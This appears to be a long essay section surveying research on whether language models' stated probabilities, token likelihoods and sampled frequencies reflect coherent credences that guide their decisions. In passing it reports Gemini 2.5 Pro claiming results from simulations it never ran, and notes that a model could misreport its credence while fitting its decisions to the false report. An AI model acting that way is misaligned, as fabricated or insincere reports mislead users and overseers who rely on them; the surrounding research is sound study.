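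Sun and Zhang suggest that models, like people, may be unable to put their choice probabilities into words. The model may instead have chosen whichever option it rated highest, like the forecaster who believes 70% and always answers "Yes". If its stated probabilities were 49% for Pampers and 45% for Huggies, it would choose Pampers every time, and a small change that reversed the order would switch every choice. The stated probabilities could then stay nearly flat while the share of choices going to Pampers fell steeply. Sun and Zhang compare only the probabilities for Pampers, which doesn't show whether the order reversed. The model may also have taken the second question to be about shoppers in general.

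The token likelihoods, by contrast, agreed with the choices. In each run, Sun and Zhang read the distribution at the first token that settled the choice, such as the "P" after "I would choose". Over many runs at temperature 1, the average likelihood must equal the share of choices, because both estimate the same sum over reasoning texts. By their rough calculation, counting choices would take about 24 times as many runs as averaging likelihoods to reach the same accuracy.

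But this agreement holds only for one prompt at a time. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, the share choosing Pampers changed more sharply with price. The likelihoods would have tracked those shares too, so they can't show which prompt better represents the model's preference, if it has one.

### Is any prompt privileged?

Suppose "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.85 when the prompt about the government calls for a one-word answer, and 0.60 when it calls for a guess and a probability. Both figures can be correct because they describe different set-ups, as Popper's account of propensities would allow. But stated probabilities of 85% and 60% that the government will fall would conflict, because both are about the same event. Anyone who uses a token likelihood as the probability of the event therefore has to specify which prompt to use.

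Kim and Kang found that the bare question, which adds the least context, ranked answers little better than chance. They argue that no context is neutral and that the choice should depend on the use. If a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, they recommend using the prompt that produced the answer. That is sensible for a system deciding whether to answer a customer. It doesn't settle which prompt to use for the government question, because both prompts can produce the answer "Yes", and the user is asking about the government, not about whether to release an answer.

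Averaging over many wordings would make the result depend less on any one of them. But someone would still have to choose the wordings and their weights, and including many bare questions would add many poor readings to the average.

A yes-or-no forecast may be less sensitive to the prompt than a trivia answer. When Kim and Kang had their models answer by choosing a lettered option, changing the prompt moved the calibration comparison by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it moved by 0.148 on one set of questions and 0.343 on the other. However, both prompts required a single-letter answer, and the diaper experiment suggests that requiring a very short answer can itself change what a model chooses.

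The remaining option is to choose the prompt with the best record. This is easy with trivia, because researchers can check the answers and then adjust the readings. But the adjustment has to come from the same prompt. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to likelihoods from one context and applied it to the other. In all 20 settings, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted in the same context. Ni and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied considerably between question sets.

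Nobody can tune a prompt on the question about this government before the deadline. Tuning it on past political questions raises the reference class problem again, because a different selection of questions might favour a different prompt.

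## Seven models and the law of total probability: do stated probabilities fit together

The government in our example can fall only once before the deadline, but a forecaster can state many probabilities about it, such as the probability that it will fall, that it will survive, or that it will fall if a coalition partner leaves. These probabilities constrain one another. If a model states a 70% chance that the government will fall and a 45% chance that it will survive, we can tell before the deadline that at least one is wrong, because they add up to more than 100%.

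### Betting rates and sure losses

Subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, has the basic requirement that a person's probabilities fit together in this way. This is called *coherence*, and de Finetti recognised hardly any other requirement. In a definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes a person's probability for an event to be the rate *p* at which they would swap the certain sum *pS* for a promise of *S* if the event happens. The person must name a rate, and because *S* may be positive or negative, an opponent can take either side of the deal. The person therefore has reason to name a rate they consider fair.

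Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that the government falls and a 50% probability that it survives. The forecaster will then pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the government falls, and $0.50 for a ticket that returns $1 if it survives. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them pays, so the forecaster loses $0.10 whatever happens. If the stated probabilities were 50% and 40%, an opponent would buy both tickets from the forecaster for $0.90 and collect $1.

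Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Someone can make a Dutch book against anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability, and a converse theorem from 1955 shows that nobody can make one against a person whose probabilities obey the rules.

Frank Ramsey, who gave this argument in 1926, thought the trouble with such a forecaster was that their choices would depend on how someone worded the options, rather than that they would lose money. A related argument uses squared errors instead of bets. The squared errors of the 60% and 50% add up to 0.41 if the government falls and 0.61 if it survives. For 55% and 45%, they add up to 0.405 and 0.605, so the coherent pair has the smaller total either way. De Finetti proved a theorem of this kind, and James Joyce extended it in 1998 to other measures of error. The guarantee applies to the pair's total error, not to each forecast.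 If the government falls, moving from 60% to 55% makes the forecast of the fall worse, but moving from 50% to 45% improves the forecast of survival by slightly more.

### Early tests on language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of future events, half about English weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). The sums deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's, and larger models' sums deviated less.

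Their explanation is that each answer mixes a coherent underlying probability with a pull towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster with an underlying probability of θ states 0.8θ + 0.1. With underlying values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the sum described above equals zero, but the forecaster states 0.50, 0.34 and 0.74, so the sum becomes 0.10. Incoherent statements can therefore come from coherent underlying probabilities. The same forecaster would pass the simplest test, that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, because the pull lowers 0.8 to 0.74 and raises 0.2 to 0.26.

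In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to real forecasting questions. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. From these they generated logically related questions, asked each one separately, and checked the answers for consistency in ten ways.

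They measured inconsistency by the profit of an imaginary trader. The forecaster's probability *F* is the opening price, and a trader who moves it to *p* gains ln(*p*/*F*) if the event happens and ln((1−*p*)/(1−*F*)) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities *a* and *b*, it is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

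The 60% and 50% from our example score 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, an error of the same size, but they score 0.057 because this measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the two sites and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question. Forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores, but this depended on the check. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), the correlation was 0.92 on the sites' questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, respectively.

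Better models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a forecaster more coherent improved its accuracy. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its answer with the value the trader would bet on. This improved coherence on the rules they corrected for, but it did not reliably improve coherence on other rules, or accuracy.

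### Potash's experiment

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. It applies when an event *X* depends on a hidden fact that could be in one of several states, $z_1$, $z_2$ and so on. Each state contributes its own probability times the probability of *X* in that state:

$$P(X) = P(z_1)\,P(X \mid z_1) + P(z_2)\,P(X \mid z_2) + \dots$$

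For the government, the hidden fact could be whether a coalition partner has secretly decided to leave. If there is a 40% chance that it has, and the government has a 90% chance of falling if the partner has decided to leave and a 30% chance if it hasn't, the overall chance of a fall is 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, or 54%. A model that gives these three figures but puts the overall chance at 70% is incoherent. Potash chose the rule because Scientist AI, a proposal for a safer kind of AI system, relies on a predictor that satisfies it.

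In Potash's items, the model has to infer the hidden fact from invented records. One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful news sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless ones in 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. The item also lists the sources' track records and their current reports, including one from the Vigoum Gazette that the plant will stay open. These are the correct answers to the five questions:

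| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

Closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful, because its report is then stronger evidence. The probabilities of closure in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, add up to the overall probability: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

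Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so it never saw its other answers. Potash combined the last four answers into a total *D* and compared it with the direct answer in log-odds:

$$r = \ln\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}$$

A model that got the four parts right but answered 40% to the direct question would have a residual *r* of 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

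A single residual could be an accident of wording, so Potash asked some of the items in three wordings. Suppose a model's residuals for an item are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. They average out to zero, and the model is merely unstable. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the variance is the same, 0.04, but the model contradicts itself under every wording. If $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for item *i* and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between wordings, the persistent part is

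$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}}$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains in an average of three. The persistent residual would be zero if every item were like the first example, and √(0.09 − 0.013) ≈ 0.28 if every item were like the second.

| Model | Average size of residual | Same, in percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
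| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The first two models are coherent to within about two points on average. Opus's persistent residual is zero, but the interval reaches 0.14, so this doesn't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini and GLM have the same average residual, but more of GLM's is noise, which averaging several answers would reduce. Averaging wouldn't reduce Gemini's persistent part, and a fixed correction wouldn't help much because the errors differ in direction from item to item. DeepSeek is nearly exact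 on most items and far off on a few.

All seven models did well on simple items that included every number. The largest residuals came from claims with several linked parts and sources described only in words, where they averaged 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When one wording of a question led to longer reasoning than another, the answers were no more coherent.

Within each model, answers with larger residuals were further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because if the direct answer and the total differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more. A large residual is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show which number is less accurate. When the residual was above 0.5, the total was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for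 Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

A small residual is much less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true probabilities by 0.34 on average, about four times its average residual. Some of that error comes from items that describe rates only in words, where the model has to estimate the number that a word like "usually" stands for.

### One conversation or several

Models are far more coherent when they can see their other answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to related questions about future events. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, most sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for nearly every model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

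Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same with stock returns. They asked 15 models, in separate sessions, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case the answers were 0.4000 for a small loss, 0.3833 for a small gain, and 0.8167 for either. An opponent who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sells a third of one on the last makes 0.011 whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased the profit against GPT-OSS-120B, and asking it about all 14 ranges at once nearly eliminated the profit.

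A model that has just written 70% for a fall can get 30% for survival by subtraction, without estimating anything about the government. Asking in separate conversations is a stricter test, because the answers can add up to 100% only if something in the network leads to compatible numbers each time. Each conversation could be treated as a separate forecaster, in which case 60% for a fall and 50% for survival are merely a disagreement, as they would be between two people. That may be a fair defense of the model, but a user who relies on both answers and buys a bet on each outcome at those probabilities still loses money whichever happens.

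Coherence also differs between the three readings. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. The sum was off by 0.122 on average for the stated probabilities and by 0.293 for the token likelihoods of "yes". Going by the likelihoods, the model answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

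Sampled frequencies can be incoherent even when the credences behind them are coherent. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of three politicians has a one-in-three chance of becoming the next prime minister. If the forecaster always gives the more likely answer, it will say "No" for each of them, so the three frequencies of "Yes" will add up to 0 instead of 1.

### New evidence and no evidence

Subjectivists also hold that someone who learns that the coalition partner has decided to leave should adopt the probability they previously gave on that condition. In the example above, their probability of a fall would go from 54% to 90%, or to 30% if they learned that the partner was staying. By the law of total probability, the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present 54%. A forecaster who expects their probability to rise on average should therefore raise it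 now.

Models have broken this rule while reasoning. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used a second model to rate the belief expressed at the start and end of a model's reasoning. On forecasting and other questions, the starting belief predicted the change, and reasoning tended to strengthen whichever view the model first favoured. Where this tendency was stronger, Brier scores were worse. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the second model inferred the ratings from the text, so they are not stated probabilities.

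A model's own previous answer adds no information about the question, so it shouldn't shift the probabilities on average either. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers kept in context. Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Further training reduced the drift but had mixed effects on calibration. With five sample answers in the prompt, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on one question set and rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on another.

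When a prompt supplies all the numbers, updating is a calculation, and models can do it if they can reason first or run code. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented protein classes, starting probabilities and experimental results. By the end, models that answered without reasoning gave the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact calculation did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact calculation. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it ran the simulations and came close to the exact answer.

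Larger models also do better, at least among base models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.906, from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), between the logarithm of a model's parameter count and a measure of Bayesian updating based on token likelihoods.

### Coherent and wrong

Coherence can be tested on a unique event because the test compares probabilities with one another and not with an outcome. Andrews and Sarkar applied their test to stock returns up to ten years away. For the same reason, the test can't detect errors that are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that the Gazette is careful, an 80% chance that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Together these imply a 75% chance of closing. If the model also gives 75% when asked directly, its residual is zero, although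 the right answer is 31%. A model that answers 50% every time also satisfies the law of total probability. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

Incoherence doesn't show that a forecaster has no beliefs, either. People fail these tests regularly, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully fit together.

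A subjectivist can accept all of this. Coherence plays the same role for degrees of belief as logical consistency does for beliefs. Someone who contradicts themselves has certainly made a mistake, but avoiding contradictions doesn't make their beliefs true. Ramsey also wanted degrees of belief to match frequencies. He thought the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard ties the probability to facts about the world, but it brings back the problem of choosing a reference class, which is much harder for governments than for toadstools.

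The subjectivist has a better answer to the complaint that a model can produce coherent numbers by calculation, which is that people calculate too. Someone who is 70% sure that the government will fall may subtract to get 30% for its survival, and the 30% is their own probability if they would trade at it. De Finetti defines a person's probability by the price at which they would trade, however they arrived at it. But a model can write five coherent percentages about a textile plant without trading at any of them.

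## Sixteen questions per case: do models act on the probabilities they state

A model can state a 70% probability about the government without believing anything about it. A credence is supposed to be a state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what the agent does. If a language model has no such state, then its stated probability, token likelihood and sampled frequency can't measure one, however coherent or well calibrated they are.

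Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence was inconclusive. They gave little weight to what models write about themselves, because a network trained to imitate human language might write "I'm 70% sure" whether or not it has credences. They also argued that all three readings could mislead us even if models have credences.

### Objections to each reading

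A model samples its stated probability at random, so chance determines whether the number it writes is its credence. Keeling and Street accept that the centre of many answers might indicate the credence, since people's reports of their own confidence vary similarly.

Sampled frequencies depend on the user's settings, such as temperature and top-p. Top-p limits each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. In the invented government example, "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.85 when the model answers in one word. With top-p at 0.8, the set contains only "Yes", so every run gives the same answer. Keeling and Street concede that a temperature of 1 with no such limit avoids this distortion, because these settings reproduce the distribution that the network learned in training. They still see no mechanism that would make the frequencies match a credence. Such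 a mechanism is needed because the two can differ, as they do for the forecaster who is 70% confident and always answers "Yes".

A language model assigns likelihoods to tokens rather than to propositions, which are the objects of credences. Rescaling the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% likelihood of "Yes" with a 12% likelihood of "probably". The likelihoods also vary with the wording of the question, so they consider any rule that relies on one wording arbitrary.

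Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend such a rule anyway. They define a model's credence in a proposition as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here *as* is the total likelihood of all answers that assent to "Is it the case that *p*?" and *ds* is the total for those that dissent. If "Yes" and "No" were the only such answers, the definition would give the rescaled 0.895 from the government example. They exclude answers such as "I am quite sure that *p*", which combine assent with a comment on the model's own confidence. They think such comments should match the credence and so shouldn't help define it. That is a reasonable reply about "probably", but the definition still relies on one wording. Also, if an assistant were trained to pick the likelier answer, the definition would give it a credence near 100% in everything it considered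 more likely than not.

Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish a credence from a belief about a probability. Someone can be 99% confident that Paris is in France without believing that there is a 99% chance that it is there. A stated probability of 70% that the government will fall could likewise express a 70% credence that it will, or near-certainty that the political situation has a 70% propensity to bring it down.

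They think base models probably have no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but the only function of a base model's internal states is to predict text, and a false representation can do that well. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states too. This view fits awkwardly with the calibration results. The answer frequencies that Nakkiran and colleagues found well calibrated in base models would not measure beliefs, while assistants, which may have beliefs, often give badly calibrated frequencies.

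### What would count as a credence

The word "credence" has two meanings. Mentalists use it for a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Behaviourists, whose view is common in economics, take it to be whatever number makes sense of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it in the mentalist sense. An experiment on choices can measure credence directly in the behaviourist sense, but it gives only indirect evidence of credence in the mentalist sense.

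The idea of measuring belief through choices goes back to Ramsey, who held, like de Finetti, that what a person would stake on a belief shows how strongly they hold it. Suppose someone accepts a bet that wins 2 points if the government falls and loses 1 if it survives, but refuses a bet that wins 1 and loses 1. If the person cares only about points, their credence in a fall is between one third and one half. Without that condition, the refusal could instead come from a dislike of gambling. Further bets would narrow the range.

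Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that this method would work on language models. A model can't receive a payment, and payment might not affect its answers if it could. They proposed looking for beliefs inside the network instead, and gave four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same result when a sentence is reworded. It should be uniform, so that one method of decoding works for cities as well as for numbers. And the model should use it to produce its output. All four are matters of degree. Accuracy can't be checked on open questions about future events, so a state would have to qualify as a belief on settled facts before anyone could use it to measure what the model believes about the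 government.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system based on its behavior, without examining its internals. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition says that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, predicts its actions well enough. A model can meet this standard without having real money at stake, as long as it chooses as if it had a particular credence and cared about the payoffs in the prompt.

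### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist standard into an experiment. They took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science survey experiment and judged which of two conditions had the higher average outcome. For every case, they collected 16 answers:

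| Kind of answer | Number | Example from the kidney cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | A number from 0 to 1, a five-point scale of likelihood, or one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
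| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

The last three rows match. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. At a probability of *p*, the expected gain is

$$pr - (1-p)$$

This is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The same threshold applies if missing a case is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary screening, because screening then avoids an expected loss of *pr* and risks an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. An agent that cares only about the stated payoffs should therefore make the same choice in all three versions.

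They then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. The written probability scatters around *z*. For each decision *j*, the chance that the model acts (by screening the patient, say, or accepting the bet) rises with *z*:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The slope $\beta_j$ must be positive, and the larger it is, the more sharply the model switches from not acting to acting as *z* rises. Together, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to act or not. With a slope of 3 and an $\alpha_j$ of 4.16, that value is 20%. The model would then act 8% of the time at a *z* of 10%, and 83% at a *z* of 30%.

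The restrictions make this a test of belief. With flexible enough curves, one number could encode any pattern of answers, even one where a model screened patients at 10% and 30% but not at 20%. Smolin and Wilder also tried looser curves and a second hidden number, and neither improved the predictions. If the decisions had depended on something quite separate from the reported probabilities, a second number should have helped.

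For the main test, they fitted the curves on four fifths of the cases and held back the rest. For each held-back case, they estimated *z* from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions alone and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. For the most capable of the nine language models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, where chance is 0.5, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

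The predictions also carried over to new kinds of decision. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on two of the three matched versions, such as thresholds and error costs, and predicted the choices in the third. They did the same with domains, fitting on two and predicting the third. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the version and the domain were new. This comes close to Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, although it concerns behaviour and not an internal state.

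A user normally has one stated probability, not 16 answers, so it matters how much of *z* that number captures. For the best models, predictions from the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the improvement over chance achieved by predictions from all the other answers combined. For example, if predictions from all the other answers had a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, predictions from the stated probability would have a concordance above 0.86.

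Like AUROC, though, concordance depends only on order, so the inferred thresholds are a better check on the values themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison, the inferred thresholds were close to the ones in the prompt, and it made little difference which of the three versions the prompt used. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. They suggest that such models can still have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities, so a model might state 60% but turn down a bet at 2 to 1.

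Strong models' answers may agree simply because every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model could write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly. The estimate would still have to be similar each time. But a risk formula for kidney disease, attached to a program that compares its output with a threshold, would pass the test perfectly, and few people would say that the formula believes anything. An interpretationist can reply that the formula works only for kidney disease, whereas the same language model also judged card-table accusations and survey experiments, and nobody programmed it to make the comparison.

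None of the cases involved a future event, either. The patient already had the disease or didn't, the player already had a role, and the survey experiments were over.

### What a decision reveals beyond the stated number

Earlier in 2026, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues including Wilder, tested stated probabilities without assuming anything about a model's preferences. The researchers used four medical tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide.

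If the stated probability sums up what the model believes, the model's decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of illness, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 20 of the 100 and clears the other 80. Suppose also that half of the diagnosed patients are ill (10 of 20), but only a quarter of the cleared ones are (20 of 80). The model has then distinguished between patients to whom it gave the same probability, so its decisions used information that the stated probability didn't reflect.

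As the stated probability rises, the model should also move towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that such an experiment can check. If and only if both hold, some set of goals would lead a roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs to behave exactly as the model does.

All 16 combinations of four models and four tasks failed the first condition, though for most models the failures were small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were consistent with a weaker form in which the choices need not change at every step, and only Llama on the fever task violated it.

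Random scatter could explain some of the failures. Suppose a model's credence for a patient is 40%, but it happens to write 30% in one conversation and makes its decision in another. The decision reflects the 40%, so it carries information that the written 30% lacks, even though the model acted on its belief. A later result from Smolin and Wilder fits this explanation. When they compared decisions with the *z* inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions' extra information about the outcome was below 5% on their measure for highly capable models. But they used newer models, different tasks and a different measure, so scatter may not be the whole explanation.

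A sufficiently sophisticated model could meet both conditions without being sincere, by misreporting its credence and making its decisions fit the false report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not detect this.

### Bets on open questions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested bets on questions much more like the one about the government. They began with a fair coin that a market priced at 25% for heads, and gave each model $100. A model told to maximise its expected money should bet all of it on heads. One told to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses, should bet a third:

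$$\frac{0.50 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \times \$100 \approx \$33$$

GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models got every version exactly right, and only one of the seven models, Gemma 2 9B, ever bet on the wrong side. The researchers then used Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence either as a written number or as a token likelihood. In a later prompt, they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

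No model's bets matched the direction of its confidence more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models usually bet against their own confidence. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting would have been.

The models saw the market's probability only when they had to bet, which makes their bets harder to interpret. Suppose a model states 70% and then learns that the market's probability is 40%. If it treats the market as evidence and lowers its estimate to 50%, it should still bet on "Yes", because the price is only 40%. But if it adopts the market's 40%, neither side is worth betting on, and we can infer little about its original 70% from the side it picks. The directions of the bets under the two goals had a correlation of around 90%, so the bets did follow some pattern. The models may have habitually backed the market's favourite,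 or they may have acted on a belief that their stated confidence failed to capture. Asking them for a probability again after showing them the market's would help distinguish these explanations.

Two other experiments avoided this complication and showed a weaker gap of the same kind. In one, a model answering trivia questions could call a search tool if it was unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence reading the link was close to zero. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and models were only moderately more likely to stand by answers they had been confident in. Across all the experiments, better calibration barely predicted whether a model acted on its confidence, with an average correlation of 0.17.

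Pal and colleagues also compared how well the three readings matched the models' actions. Sampled frequencies matched best, with an average consistency of 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.47 for token likelihoods and 0.36 for stated probabilities. But the researchers used sampling only in the experiment with the doubting user and stated probabilities only in the other two, so the averages come from different tasks.

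Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a large gap between stated confidence and decisions in somewhat newer models than those in the experiments above, which date from 2024 and 2025. They gave ten models 1 point for a right answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but with penalties of 10 or more, only 19% of its decisions were consistent with the confidence it stated. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

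The stated confidences were still useful. When the researchers had a program, instead of the model, decide whether to answer by applying the rule to each stated confidence, GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

By Ramsey's standard, a model that answers at a penalty of 100 is at least 99% sure, provided it cares about the points. But post-training may have given it a strong tendency to answer questions, which could lead it to answer even when its credence is low. Smolin and Wilder may have found much better agreement because both options in their prompts were ordinary multiple-choice answers, while the cautious option in Wang and colleagues' experiment was to leave a question unanswered. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates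 of success, although those estimates were too high.

### How much of the doubt remains

For the best models, a single stated probability predicts decisions in other conversations so well that the random variation between draws must be small compared with the differences between cases. This weakens the objection that a stated number is only one random draw. It also supports using the number to predict what a model will do when a prompt spells out the payoffs. The number predicts decisions much less accurately when the model has other reasons to act, as when it could leave a question unanswered.

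The experiments strengthen the case against sampled frequencies. Smolin and Wilder sampled all their answers at a temperature of 1, which Keeling and Street accept as undistorted. More capable models switched more abruptly from not acting to acting as *z* passed the threshold. A model with a *z* of 30% and a threshold of 20% will therefore screen the patient in nearly every run, and that frequency reflects the threshold as much as the credence. Even the models that behave most consistently as if they had a credence lack the mechanism Keeling and Street wanted, which would make the credence show up as a frequency.

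Smolin and Wilder did not examine token likelihoods, so they leave open how the likelihood of a token relates to the probability of a proposition. Pal and colleagues did examine token likelihoods, and found that models often bet against those too.

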